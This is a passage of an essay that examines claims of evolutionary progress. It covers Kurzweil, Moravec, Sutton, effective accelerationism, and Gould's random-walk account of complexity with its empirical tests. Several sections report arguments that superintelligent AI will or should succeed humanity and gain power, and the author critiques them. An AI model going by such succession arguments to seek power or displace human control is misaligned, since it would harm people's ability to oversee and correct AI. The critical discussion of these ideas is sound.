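The equations, like the definition, do not include beauty or love. Their variables are computing power, knowledge about building computers, money and time. If *W* stood instead for knowledge about building weapons, and better weapons helped their makers design the next generation, the mathematics would be the same. Kurzweil could add a variable for love, but he would need evidence that it grows along with the others, and he offered none. His list of what evolution moves toward therefore includes some qualities that his theory predicts and others that he hopes for.

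Kurzweil could defend the value claim better by appealing to the market, because customers choose products, whereas animals do not choose the pressures that shape them. When one of his own companies made a slightly more intelligent speech recogniser, sales rose, and the company could not give away versions two generations old. Technology that people choose should serve human purposes better than natural selection does, and some of it clearly has. More than four in ten children died before the age of five in 1800, compared with about one in twenty-five now. But people also pay for weapons and addictive drugs, and those with no money have little influence on what companies make. If machines eventually make most of the choices, those choices could stop reflecting human wishes at all.

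Kurzweil is more cautious about the future than the word "inexorably" suggests. He wrote in 2005 that the Singularity would also increase people's power to act on their destructive inclinations, and in 2024 that human survival is in question if people mishandle the new technologies. A good outcome therefore depends on human decisions, which the law does not predict. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, compares Kurzweil to Teilhard and the philosopher Hegel because all three treat history as moving toward a goal. Bess answers that humanity probably has no fixed destiny, and recalls how close Kennedy and Khrushchev came to nuclear war in 1962.

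### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued for machine successors in *Mind Children* (1988), before Kurzweil stated his law. People inherit genes from their parents and language, skills and knowledge from their culture, and Moravec thought the cultural inheritance now mattered more. Genes still have to build the brains that carry culture, but he argued that culture would no longer need human bodies once machines could learn everything people know and could build and improve themselves. He considered such machines humanity's children because they would descend from human minds, as babies descend from human bodies. In *Robot* (1999) he recommended giving them every advantage, and wrote that people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

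Calling machines children is not absurd. Adopted children are heirs even though they do not share their parents' genes, and many people would rather pass on what they know and love than their eye colour. Parents also expect their children to outlive them and often hope they will do better. On this view, refusing to make way for wiser machines would be like refusing to let one's children grow up.

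But machines could inherit human knowledge without human affections. Parents who welcome being surpassed usually assume that their children will be able to enjoy their lives and will care about other people. Moravec's argument depends on the trend and projection claims, because machines must go on to surpass people, and on the value claim, because the machines must be worth making way for. Descent from human culture supports the value claim only if the machines inherit what is good in that culture along with its science and engineering.

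Moravec also gave a less comforting reason to expect succession. He held that species almost never survive meeting a superior competitor, and cited South America, where many native mammals disappeared after a land bridge formed to the north. The computer scientist Bill Joy quoted this passage with alarm in *Wired* in 2000, and proposed giving up research into the most dangerous technologies. Kurzweil agreed with Joy that such technologies were feasible but rejected his proposal. The South American example is less one-sided than Moravec suggested, since opossums and armadillos travelled north and still live in the United States. "Superior" here also means only better at surviving the competition, and Bostrom later rejected the inference that what is fitter is also worthier.

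As a forecast, the argument depended partly on the price of hardware. Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with programs that detect edges and motion. Grace calculated in 2015 that if his estimate were right, and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". On that estimate, renting as much computing power as a human brain has would have cost less than $100 an hour since about 2009. Hardware alone was not enough, although AI has advanced quickly since then as software and hardware improved together.

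### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he endorsed Moravec's advice and asked why the most intelligent beings should not become powerful. He gave a more careful argument in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

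1. No government or organisation can decide on behalf of all humanity, and people do not agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI or to AI-enhanced people is inevitable. His argument has the advantage of not requiring any trend in the history of life, so it would be just as strong if intelligence had evolved only once, by luck.

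The first and fourth premises are the weakest. Humanity can stop a technology without agreeing about everything, since governments that agreed on little else phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. On the fourth premise, humans dominate other primates, but the most intelligent people seldom rule countries. Power also depends on laws, cooperation and how much someone wants it, so an AI with modest aims might never take control. Patel accepted all four premises, which let him concentrate on whether succession would be good.

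The premises do not settle that, because none of them is about value. Sutton acknowledged in the interview that some possible outcomes are bad, but he has been more confident elsewhere. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that in Singapore he called the creation of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good" and AI "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe". The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* (2026) recommends embracing this step with courage and pride. But inevitability is not a reason for pride, since people are not proud that the Sun will burn out.

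Sutton gave Patel other reasons for optimism. He divided the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, planets that give rise to life, and now designed beings. He said that animals and plants copy themselves without anyone understanding how they work, but people will understand the minds they design and so can change them deliberately. He is open to change because he finds the present situation "pretty bad" and humanity's record far from perfect. He also said that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring.

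Patel replied that kinship is not enough reason to hand over power. Nazis were human, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be right to worry. He also argued that being dissatisfied with the present does not justify every change. A Russian who wanted to be rid of the tsar would still have had good reason to ask what the Bolsheviks intended. Patel suggested treating AIs the way sensible parents treat their children. Such parents don't plan their children's whole lives, but they try to teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, though he agreed that any change should be voluntary.

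Sutton's own account of AI makes his claim about design harder to believe. He expects future AI to learn continually from its own experience, and engineers can understand a system's learning method thoroughly without knowing what it has learned.

Sutton also makes a moral argument that does not depend on evolution. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and thinks some of them might be more like citizens than tools, though not, for example, self-driving cars. If such systems have interests, this is a serious reason to treat them well. But citizens have to share power, so this is not a reason for humans to give up their own.

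### Effective accelerationism

*Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced a movement named effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022. He was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist whom the investor Joe Lonsdale later interviewed under his real name in *Accelerate or Die!*. In July 2022, Verdon and a co-author using the name bayeslord set out the movement's theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

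Jezos and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation. He proposed that when an outside source of energy drives a collection of matter, the matter may settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and releasing it as heat. They infer that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy. Living things do this, intelligent ones do it better, and companies and markets do it on a larger scale. They therefore regard capitalism as a form of intelligence, and want to speed up the process and carry intelligence into non-biological forms. They describe this as following the "will of the universe".

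The theory depends on all four claims, which are supposed to follow from physics. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies the supposed thermodynamic principle as the core of the movement. The physics behind it includes the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares a process with its exact reverse. If the process produces entropy Δ*S*, it is e^(Δ*S*/*k*) times as likely as the reverse (*k* here is Boltzmann's constant). A change that produces a lot of entropy is therefore very unlikely to reverse. But the theorem does not show that matter will undergo that change rather than another, or undergo it soon. Burning a book produces far more entropy than leaving it on a shelf, yet books can last for centuries because paper needs a high temperature to catch fire.

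If the goal were to produce entropy, burning a library would be better than keeping it. Jezos and bayeslord avoid this conclusion by writing that greater civilisations convert energy to "utility", meaning something useful to the civilisation. That is a different goal, and the laws of thermodynamics do not favour it over any other use of energy. One reader answered their appeal to the will of the universe with a story about a doctor who spends an appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle and declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body could feed younger living things.

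Jezos and bayeslord have a better argument that relies little on physics. Officials who try to control an economy work with crude models and incomplete information, and their mistakes affect everyone. When many companies try different things, some find uses for a new technology that no planner would have foreseen. This is a good reason to allow experiments, especially where failure harms only the people who chose to take part. It is a weaker reason when one company's mistake could harm everyone, because society then cannot learn by letting that company fail.

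They also consider the worry that machines might be highly intelligent "zombies" with no consciousness, but dismiss it because they think such machines would be at an evolutionary disadvantage compared with conscious ones. The value claim depends most on this step, since they speak of carrying the "light of consciousness" to the stars. Their only support for the supposed disadvantage is the assumption that any sufficiently large and well-organised intelligence becomes conscious. That assumption would rule out such zombies altogether, and without it they have given no reason why a conscious machine should capture energy better than an unconscious one.

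## Gould's argument that complexity spreads without being driven

Spencer, Teilhard and Kurzweil each looked for something that drove life to become more complex. Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist at Harvard, thought no such drive was needed. In *Full House* (1996), he accepted that the most complex organisms have become more complex over time, but argued that this would have happened even if lineages had lost complexity as often as they gained it.

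### The left wall

Gould explained the idea with an imaginary country whose hundred inhabitants all weigh 50 pounds, the least a person can weigh and survive. The government then stops enforcing thinness. Fifteen people start eating more, and after two years they average 150 pounds. The other 85 still weigh 50 pounds, but the country's average has risen to 65. The average could only rise, because everyone started at the minimum weight.

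Life started in a similar position. Chemical reactions in the early oceans could produce only something very simple. Gould drew his graphs with complexity increasing to the right, so he called the minimum complexity needed for life the left wall. *Stephen Jay Gould, the prokaryotes and their evolution in a geological context* (Westall, 2003) dates the oldest fossils to almost 3.5 billion years ago. These fossils are of single cells close to the wall. Their descendants could stay simple or become more complex, but had almost no room to become simpler. As life diversified, some lineages therefore ended up farther from the wall, and the graph grew a long tail on the right.

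Gould argued that the most common level of complexity has always been that of bacteria. Cells with nuclei appeared less than two billion years ago, and animals only about 580 million years ago, when five-sixths of life's history was over. Bacteria still thrive nearly everywhere, and he thought every age had been the Age of Bacteria. His list of the most complex organisms of successive periods includes a jellyfish, a trilobite, an armoured fish, a dinosaur and a human being, none of which descends from the one before. He rejected Julian Huxley's proposal to measure progress by the upper level that life has reached, because that level describes a few species and not life in general.

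Gould overstated the dominance of bacteria when he wrote that they win by any fair criterion. They far outnumber other organisms, but taxonomists have named about a million species of insect and only tens of thousands of bacteria, though most bacterial species are probably still undiscovered. Gould also cited an estimate by the physicist Thomas Gold that underground bacteria might weigh 200 trillion tons, possibly more than all other life. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon and plants about 450 billion. These corrections don't undermine Gould's argument, which depends only on very simple organisms having remained abundant while a few lineages became more complex.

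### A random walk beside a wall

Gould borrowed a standard example from teachers of probability to show that random movement can have a predictable result. A drunkard leaves a bar and staggers across the pavement between the building's wall and the gutter. Each stagger is equally likely to take him either way. He cannot pass through the wall, so he always ends up in the gutter, although he never tries to reach it.

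A slightly different model, with no gutter, shows how far lineages should spread. Let a lineage's complexity be its distance from the wall, starting at zero. At each step it is equally likely to move one unit up or down, except that at zero it can only move up. Without the wall, its position after *n* steps would follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of √*n*. The wall folds the left half of that curve onto the right half, so the mean distance from the wall is √(2*n*/π), or about 0.8√*n*, which is about 8 after 100 steps and 80 after 10,000.

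The maximum distance from the wall rises too. Among 1,000 such lineages, the farthest is typically about 34 units away after 100 steps and about 340 after 10,000. Yet lineages are still most concentrated near the wall. After 10,000 steps, about 8% are between 1 and 10 units away, 4.6% between 101 and 110, and 1% between 201 and 210.

The share of lineages between 1 and 10 units from the wall falls from 65% after 100 steps to about 8% later. Gould's peak stays in place and grows taller, which requires lineages to multiply as well as wander. If their number increased from 1,000 to 100,000 over the same period, the number in that band would rise from about 650 to about 8,000.

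Daniel McShea, whose tests of the idea Gould relied on, calls a trend of this kind passive. In a driven trend, lineages change in one direction more often than in the other. Even a modest bias has a large effect on the average:

| Chance that a step leads up | Mean distance after 10,000 steps | Mean distance after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (passive) | 80 | 800 |
| 55% (driven upward) | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |
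| 45% (driven downward) | about 5 | about 5 |

With the upward bias, almost no lineage remains near the wall after 10,000 steps. The survival of so many bacteria therefore counts against a drive that acts on all lineages, but not against one that acts only on some, such as animals.

Gould thought any bias was probably slight and toward simplicity, because so many species become parasites and lose organs they no longer need. He hesitated because biologists tend to judge parasites by their adult form. The crab parasite *Sacculina* is very simple as an adult, but its larvae pass through several elaborate stages, one of which pierces the crab and injects the cells that grow into the adult. He also claimed that the right tail would keep growing even if most lineages tended to become simpler. The model supports this only weakly. With a 45% chance of moving up, the average soon stops rising, and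 at any moment only about one lineage in 20,000 is fifty or more units from the wall. The maximum would still rise as lineages multiplied, but very slowly.

The model assumes that complexity has no upper limit, that all steps are the same size, and that complex lineages survive and branch as often as simple ones. A critical review, *The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity*, objects that organisms cannot become complex by chance alone. New parts use energy, so natural selection will remove them unless their benefits at least make up for it. This is true, but a random walk describes the direction of the steps, not their causes. Selection could drive every step while favouring gains in complexity in one place and losses in another. Gould expected this because climates warm and cool and seas advance and retreat without lasting direction. The objection is stronger if the energy burden of new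 parts grows as organisms become more complex. Losses would then become more likely farther from the wall, and the spread would eventually stop.

### What the argument removes

The random walk is consistent with part of the trend claim, since both the maximum and the average rise. (The journalist Robert Wright, in Beliefnet's *The Accidental Creationist* (2002), complained that Gould had not conceded even this much in 1989.) Gould's argument challenges the cause claim. Undirected change beside a wall also produces a rising maximum, so the rise alone is not enough to show that something favours complexity, as it had seemed to. The argument does not prove that there was no drive either. Gould saw that testing for one would require studying lineages that started well away from the wall and were free to move either way, which palaeontologists had only begun to do.

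Gould explained the spread of complexity by general causes, a wall of minimum complexity and a growing number of lineages, so he did not attribute its whole history to luck. He expected a right tail of more complex organisms to develop almost every time life began. But he denied that complexity arose because it was generally an advantage. He compared a robber who shoots a shopkeeper with a policeman who aims at the robber and kills the shopkeeper by mistake. The shopkeeper dies in both cases, and someone who knew where everyone was standing could have predicted it, but only the robber intended it.

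The palaeontologist Roger Thomas suggested that even if rising complexity is a side effect, it is the main one and deserves attention for that reason. Gould replied that people single it out because it produced them. A progressivist could still answer that a reliable side effect is enough for a forecast, but the forecast would be modest. In an undirected walk, doubling the average distance from the wall takes four times as long, so the rise slows down, whereas Kurzweil expected it to accelerate. The model also does not predict what kind of complexity will appear. A lineage can move away from the wall by acquiring more kinds of leaf or a more elaborate life cycle, without becoming any more intelligent.

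### Replaying the tape of life

Gould had already argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if the history of life were rewound like a tape to the time of the Burgess Shale and run again, it would almost certainly produce nothing like human intelligence. The Burgess Shale is a bed of rock in the Canadian Rockies that preserves soft-bodied animals from about 508 million years ago. Gould thought nobody looking at these animals could have told which lineages would survive. One of them, *Pikaia*, was a small swimmer with a stiffening rod along its back, and he took it for an early relative of the vertebrates. If such animals had died out, there would have been no fish and no people.

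In a 1994 article for Scientific American, Gould defined contingency as the shaping of the present by "long chains of unpredictable antecedent states". His argument from contingency is independent of his claim that complexity spread by a random walk. Complexity could be strongly driven and still take a different form in every replay of evolution. Intelligence might also evolve reliably even if complexity spread without being driven, once some lineages had spread far enough.

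Palaeontologists have since identified many of the strangest Burgess animals, including *Opabinia*, as relatives of living groups such as the arthropods. This weakens Gould's claim that the Cambrian seas held far more basic body plans than exist today, but it does not show that the survivors were predictable. His larger difficulty was that life's history has happened only once. In PBS's *Stephen Jay Gould*, he answered a question about evolution on other worlds by saying that all life on Earth probably shares one origin, and so cannot show whether life had to be organised as it is. His confidence about intelligence is hard to justify for the same reason.

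### Convergence

Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist whose early work on the Burgess Shale Gould had celebrated, drew the opposite conclusion. In *The Crucible of Creation* (1998) and *Life's Solution* (2003), he argued that evolution has in effect run many replays already, because separate lineages keep arriving at the same designs, a pattern called convergence. Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera-like eyes, with a lens that focuses light on a retina, although their last common ancestor had at most very simple eyes. Bats and dolphins independently evolved the ability to find prey by echo. South America once had a relative of the marsupials with sabre teeth much like those of the sabre-toothed cats.

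Conway Morris explained this by arguing that only a few designs work. Physics limits the ways an eye can form an image or an animal can swim fast, so lineages evolve the same few solutions wherever they start. He thought intelligence was one of these solutions, since apes, dolphins and crows all developed large brains and flexible behaviour, and concluded that something like a human being was close to inevitable once animals existed. But he suspected that planets suitable for life were extremely rare, and gave *Life's Solution* the subtitle "Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe".

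His examples show that evolution is more repeatable than Gould suggested, but they are not fully independent replays. Octopuses and vertebrates both build their eyes using versions of a gene called *Pax6* that they inherited from their common ancestor. Convergence is also most exact among close relatives in similar places. The biologist Jonathan Losos found that *Anolis* lizards on the four largest Caribbean islands had repeatedly evolved the same types, such as long-legged lizards that live near the ground and short-legged ones that creep along twigs. In New Zealand, which had almost no land mammals except bats, moas and kiwis evolved, but nothing like a deer or a monkey did.

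A list of convergences also omits everything that evolved only once, such as the elephant's trunk and human language. Simplification can be convergent too, as in the many unrelated fish, shrimps and insects that have lost their eyes in dark caves. Convergence therefore shows that similar conditions often produce similar results, which is compatible with selection not favouring complexity in general. It gives some support to the view that large brains are a repeatable solution for certain kinds of animal, such as crows, but only one species has evolved the ability to build telescopes.

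### Replays in a laboratory

Bacteria reproduce fast enough for biologists to run Gould's experiment on a small scale. In February 1988 Richard Lenski, then at the University of California, Irvine, started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain, in identical flasks. Every day his team moves a hundredth of each population to fresh food, which allows six to seven generations. The team also freezes samples at regular intervals and can revive them to start again from an earlier point.

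The twelve populations evolved similarly in many ways. All developed larger cells and faster growth, and after 50,000 generations they were on average about 70% fitter than their ancestor in direct competition. The major exception involved citrate, a chemical in the growth medium that *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. No population could eat it for more than 30,000 generations, but by about generation 31,500 one could, and that population then grew several times larger. The other eleven still could not eat citrate after more than 60,000 generations.

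Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) asked whether this population had gained the ability to eat citrate through one very rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or whether earlier changes had made it more likely. If one mutation was enough, bacteria from any period should have been equally likely to acquire the ability. The researchers restarted evolution from frozen samples of different ages in three experiments, with 72, 340 and 2,800 cultures. Seventeen cultures produced citrate-eaters, all from bacteria that had already evolved for at least 20,000 generations. The researchers found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain. Some earlier mutation had therefore made the ability much easier to acquire, long before the bacteria could benefit from citrate.

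This is good evidence for contingency, because identical environments did not produce the same innovation, and whether a replay could produce it depended on where the replay started. However, the experimental conditions were part of the obstacle. In 2016 a group led by Scott Minnich at the University of Idaho selected directly for growth on citrate and obtained 46 independent mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. History mattered a great deal when citrate was available alongside another resource, but much less when the bacteria had to use it to survive. Neither result shows how likely intelligence was to evolve. The experiments do show that gains in fitness can be predictable even when the innovations that evolve are not, so Gould and Conway Morris could each be right about different features of life.

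### How readers received *Full House*

On 7 January 1997, the Australian writer Damien Broderick described Gould's book to the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list whose members expected intelligence to keep growing. His post, *Stephen Jay Gould and Progress* (Broderick, 1997), accurately summarised the left wall and McShea's findings and asked what other readers made of them. Broderick had expected competition to drive complexity upward, because each species has to keep improving to keep pace with its rivals. This expectation is reasonable if the better competitor is usually the more complex one, but simpler organisms can also compete very successfully, as tapeworms do without a gut.

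Broderick also admired Gould's explanation of why no baseball player now has a batting average of .400. Gould argued that play had improved and the differences between players had shrunk, so the best batters no longer stood as far above the average. According to *The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity*, this example undermines the book, because Gould admits that play did improve. But Gould could consistently accept progress in sport and deny it in evolution, because baseball players train to win and lineages have no such aim.

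Professional biologists and philosophers had begun to respond before the book appeared. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould (1995) had claimed that the most common level of complexity has never changed, and the same volume printed comments by other scholars. The psychologist Steven Pinker agreed that evolution shows no progress. He added that modern Darwinians use natural selection to explain organs such as the eye, and would readily concede that it cannot explain many of the large patterns in the fossil record. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accused Gould of inventing his opponents. He said Gould kept tying belief in progress to two other ideas, that evolution is gradual and that nearly every feature is an adaptation, but he could think of no evolutionist who had combined them that way.

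### Whether Gould attacked a dead idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, made a much harsher version of Dennett's complaint. In *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* (2007), he accused Gould of attacking "romantic notions that no serious biologist had put forth since the 1960s". Yudkowsky wrote that George C. Williams had refuted these notions in 1966, and that Gould had pretended otherwise so he would appear to bring order to a confused field. He called this the moral equivalent of deliberate scientific fraud.

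Yudkowsky was right about Williams. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), Williams examined several ideas of evolutionary progress and denied that selection would produce it. He believed that most of his colleagues already agreed, but that biologists gave the public a different impression when they became philosophical. Gould must have known the book, because his Harvard colleague Richard Lewontin had praised it in *Science* for explaining evolution without any need for progress, in a review that the bookseller Powell's quotes. *Full House* credits Williams with the term "effect", meaning a consequence that selection did not favour for its own sake, but says little about his rejection of progress thirty years earlier, which Gould should have credited too.

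The claim that no serious biologist still believed in progress is false. *Full House* quotes E. O. Wilson, one of the most eminent biologists of his time, who wrote in 1992 that progress "is a property of the evolution of life as a whole". Yudkowsky himself cites as evidence a list of distinguished biologists critical of Gould, compiled by the anthropologist John Tooby, and Wilson is on it. In 1991 McShea reviewed the literature and found a consensus among evolutionists that complexity increases, but hardly any data to support it. Gould himself had once believed in progress. As a young man he admired Julian Huxley, and in 1970, four years after Williams's book, he wrote that most major groups of animals have a history of mechanical improvement.

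Gould credited the palaeontologist Steven Stanley with showing in 1973 that body size can increase through random change away from a lower limit. He also wrote that virtually every evolutionist who had looked at variation across all of life had reached the same conclusion as Gould. Many of his examples of the progressive view came from outside biology, including a best-selling self-help book and a football player who joked about moving up the evolutionary ladder. These were suitable examples for a popular book, and they showed the kind of public misunderstanding that had worried Williams.

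Yudkowsky had a better objection to the random walk itself. Williams had argued that in each generation selection adds information to a species' genes and copying errors destroy some, and that errors destroy more when there is more to destroy. In the simplest version, if selection adds an amount *a* per generation and errors remove a fraction *u* of the total, the total settles at *a*/*u*. Williams suggested that all but the simplest organisms may have been near such a ceiling since about the Cambrian. Gould's model has no ceiling, and it makes gains and losses equally likely, whereas a species well below the ceiling should gain information more often than it loses it.

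The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment on the post that complexity can mean many things besides the amount of information in the genes. Yudkowsky replied that Williams had made a similar case about the form of the body. But Yudkowsky conceded more to progressivism than Gould did. If early life was far below the ceiling, it had a real tendency to accumulate genetic information. Yudkowsky agreed that there had been eras of genuine progress, following improvements in how organisms correct copying errors, but denied that they were recent.

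Yudkowsky quoted John Maynard Smith, a leading British evolutionary theorist, to show how little biologists thought of Gould. Maynard Smith reported that colleagues found Gould's ideas "so confused as to be hardly worth bothering with", but he published that remark in 1995, before *Full House* came out, so it is evidence about Gould's reputation and not about this argument. Williams, whom Gould had supposedly wronged, commented more generously on Gould's 1995 chapter. He could not understand why Gould kept trying to minimise natural selection, but thought Gould had done "a great job" of explaining the role of chance in large-scale evolution.

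## Evidence on whether complexity is driven upward

Biologists have since run the kind of test that Gould wanted, mostly with methods that Daniel McShea devised. In the 1990s the usual evidence for rising complexity was still a sequence from a single cell through worms and fish to mammals and people. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, objected that this sequence is a single case, and that even a long list of increases would not establish a trend, because decreases might be just as common. He wanted unbiased samples and a measure of complexity that did not assume the answer.

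His measure counts parts and interactions whether or not they do anything useful, so a wrecked car can be as complex as a working one. If the measure included human abilities, humans would rank highest whatever the fossils showed. Leaving function out lets a biologist measure complexity first and then test whether it is associated with intelligence or success.

### Telling a driven trend from a passive one

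In McShea's simplest test, a biologist tracks the complexity of a group's least complex members over time. If a drive acts on every lineage, this minimum rises. In a passive trend, it stays near the left wall, the lower limit on complexity. A rising minimum is therefore good evidence of a drive, provided the group is also becoming more diverse. A stable minimum, like the one set by bacteria, is much weaker evidence of a passive trend, because a weak drive would also produce one.

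A more direct method is to compare ancestors with their descendants and see whether increases in complexity outnumber decreases. *Evolutionary Trends* points out that the ancestor must start well above the minimum possible complexity. Almost all the descendants of a minimal organism will be more complex than it was, whether or not anything drove the increase.

The subclade test uses the shape of a distribution to assess whether complexity is driven upward. A lower limit on complexity skews the distribution to the right, but a smaller group far out in the long tail has room to spread both ways. If its members are spread evenly around their average, the limit probably caused the skew in the larger group. If the smaller group is also skewed to the right, its lineages are probably being driven toward greater complexity.

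Whether complexity is driven upward can also depend on the scale examined. If some groups had a strong drive upward and others an equally strong drive downward, the trend across all of them would still be passive. A drive in one group is therefore poor evidence of a drive in life as a whole.

### Backbones

Vertebrae suit these tests because a backbone is a row of similar parts whose differences are easy to measure. Most fish have vertebrae that are much alike along the whole backbone, while a mammal's vertebrae differ considerably between the neck, chest and lower back. Complexity has clearly risen from fish to mammals, and McShea asked whether it also tends to rise within mammals.

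Pobojewski's *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says* describes a study in which a researcher measured six dimensions of the vertebrae of about 30 modern mammals, including squirrels, giraffes, whales and camels, and compared them with their ancestors' vertebrae. Most comparisons showed no significant change. When there was a significant change, the descendants' vertebrae were as likely to be simpler as more complex.

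However, thirty comparisons can reveal only a strong bias. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 20 or more increases out of 30 would turn up about 5% of the time, so 20 is a reasonable threshold for suspecting a drive. If the chance of an increase were 55%, a study of this size would reach that threshold only about one time in seven. Yet in the random walk beside a wall, a 55% chance of increase moves the average lineage more than ten times as far in 10,000 steps as an even chance does. McShea's result is evidence against a strong drive in mammal backbones, but he could easily have missed a weak one.

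In *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (2023), Yimeng Li and colleagues used a far larger sample, 1,136 living species, and estimated the ancestors' backbones from a family tree. Their main complexity scores depend on how evenly the vertebrae are divided among the regions of the backbone. A long-nosed armadillo with 7 neck vertebrae, 9 that carry ribs and 5 in the lower back scores higher than a two-toed sloth with 6, 23 and 3, although the sloth has eleven more vertebrae. Increases in complexity significantly outnumbered decreases, which suggests a drive. But the subclade test mostly indicated a passive trend, since skew within groups made up only a quarter to a third of the total skew. Li and colleagues concluded that the trend was mainly passive, with some driven change.

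Their index ranks whales among the mammals with the most complex trunks, because many whales have similar numbers of chest and lower-back vertebrae. But Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019) observe in *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* that whale vertebrae are highly uniform in shape. A measure based on shape would rank whales low. Whales can therefore count as evidence for or against a drive toward greater complexity, depending on the measure.

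Jones and colleagues measured the shape of the backbone in 35 living land mammals and 15 extinct synapsids, which were ancestors or close relatives of mammals. Including fossils matters because estimates from living species can miss extinct forms. They then compared seven models of how complexity had changed. A random walk fitted badly, and a steady upward trend fitted even worse. The best model had a large step up among the cynodonts, early relatives of mammals, more than 250 million years ago, and a smaller one in the Cretaceous among the northern placental mammals, the group that includes horses, dogs and people.

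They suggest that the cause was stamina. A lizard uses the same trunk muscles to run and to breathe, so it has trouble doing both at once. A diaphragm frees the trunk from most of the work of breathing, which allowed regions of the backbone to specialise. Living mammals with higher body temperatures tend to have more complex backbones, although temperature accounts for only about 22% of the variation. If this explanation is right, natural selection raised complexity twice, but for a reason particular to animals that run and breathe air.

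The best case for a sustained drive toward complexity comes from crustaceans. In 2008 Sarah Adamowicz, Andy Purvis and Matthew Wills found that many separate crustacean lineages had evolved more specialised sets of limbs, such as claws, mouthparts and paddles. Such parallel increases are hard to explain by a lower limit on complexity. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* (2020) also reports a driven trend in the genomes of photosynthetic bacteria. Neither finding has much to do with minds, since the first concerns limbs and cyanobacteria have no nervous system.

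McShea doubted that the evidence shows humans to be the most complex animals. He expected the human brain to prove extraordinarily complex, but added that the branching tentacles of fan worms probably are too, and nobody knows how to compare the two. On the general question he recommended "an emphatic agnosticism". Later studies have found drives in particular groups, evidence he lacked in 1996, but none has found a drive that acts across the animal kingdom.

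### Animals that became larger

Fossils preserve size much better than complexity, so palaeontologists can test trends in size over far longer periods. In *Two-phase increase in the maximum size of life over 3.5 billion years*, Payne, Boyer and colleagues (2009) collected 93 records of the largest known fossils from each period. They found that the maximum volume had increased by about 16 orders of magnitude, or ten million billion times.

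About three-quarters of the increase in the maximum size of organisms, measured on a logarithmic scale, came in two bursts, one about 1.9 billion years ago and the other between 600 and 450 million years ago. Between them, the maximum barely changed for roughly a billion years. If size had followed a random walk from a small starting point, the logarithm of the maximum should have grown with the square root of time, and half of the increase should have come in the first quarter of life's history. The date of the earlier burst depends on *Grypania*, a fossil that some palaeontologists interpret as a tangle of microbes. If they are right, the burst came up to 300 million years later but was about as large.

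Each burst followed an advance in complexity, first the cell with a nucleus and then bodies made of many such cells. Each also roughly coincided with a rise in atmospheric oxygen. A multicellular red alga had appeared some 600 million years before large bodies did, so complexity alone was not enough. Payne and colleagues infer that life already had the potential for larger size but needed more oxygen to reach it.

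This rules out a single random walk under constant conditions, but it does not show that the trend is driven. Lineages that vary at random below an upper limit will also spread upward when that limit rises. The trend has also nearly stopped. The largest animals are only about 30 times the volume of the largest shelled cephalopods of the Ordovician, which lived more than 440 million years ago.

In *Cope's Rule In The Evolution Of Marine Animals*, Heim, Knope and colleagues (2015) tested Cope's rule, the idea that lineages tend to evolve larger bodies. They compiled the sizes of 17,208 genera of marine animals from the past 542 million years, largely from illustrations in a fifty-volume reference work. Over that period, mean body volume rose 150-fold and the maximum more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum fell less than tenfold. They found that neutral drift from a small starting size could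 not account for these changes.

Most of the increase, however, came from classes of already large animals producing more new genera than classes of small ones, rather than from lineages growing larger. Suppose that nine-tenths of genera have a volume of 1 and the rest a volume of 1,000. If the proportions reverse, the average rises from about 101 to about 900, though no lineage has grown. Whether this counts as a drive depends partly on how the term is defined. According to *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017), many palaeontologists would call such a trend active, but McShea reserves "driven" for change that occurs within lineages or as new species form.

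*Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small* (2020) also notes that Heim's team could not include many of the tiny animals that live between grains of sand, and that including them would lower the average size. Cope's rule often fails in other groups. *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage‐specific specializations* (2023) finds no general trend in turtles and describes directional trends in size as rare among vertebrates, except in mammals and the extinct pterosaurs.

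Even a universal trend toward larger bodies would not be a trend toward complexity. In EARTH Magazine's *Bigger is better in the sea*, Heim illustrated a 150-fold increase with two sea urchins, one about two inches long and the other nearly a foot.

Larger organisms are not necessarily more complex. A giant sequoia has about 30 times the volume of a blue whale but no muscles or nerves, and the largest known bacteria are mostly hollow, with a thin layer of living matter lining the inside. A very large body needs some complexity, because diffusion alone would supply food and oxygen too slowly. *Hierarchical complexity and the size limits of life* (Heim, Payne and colleagues, 2017) otherwise describes the relationship between size and structural complexity as poorly documented.

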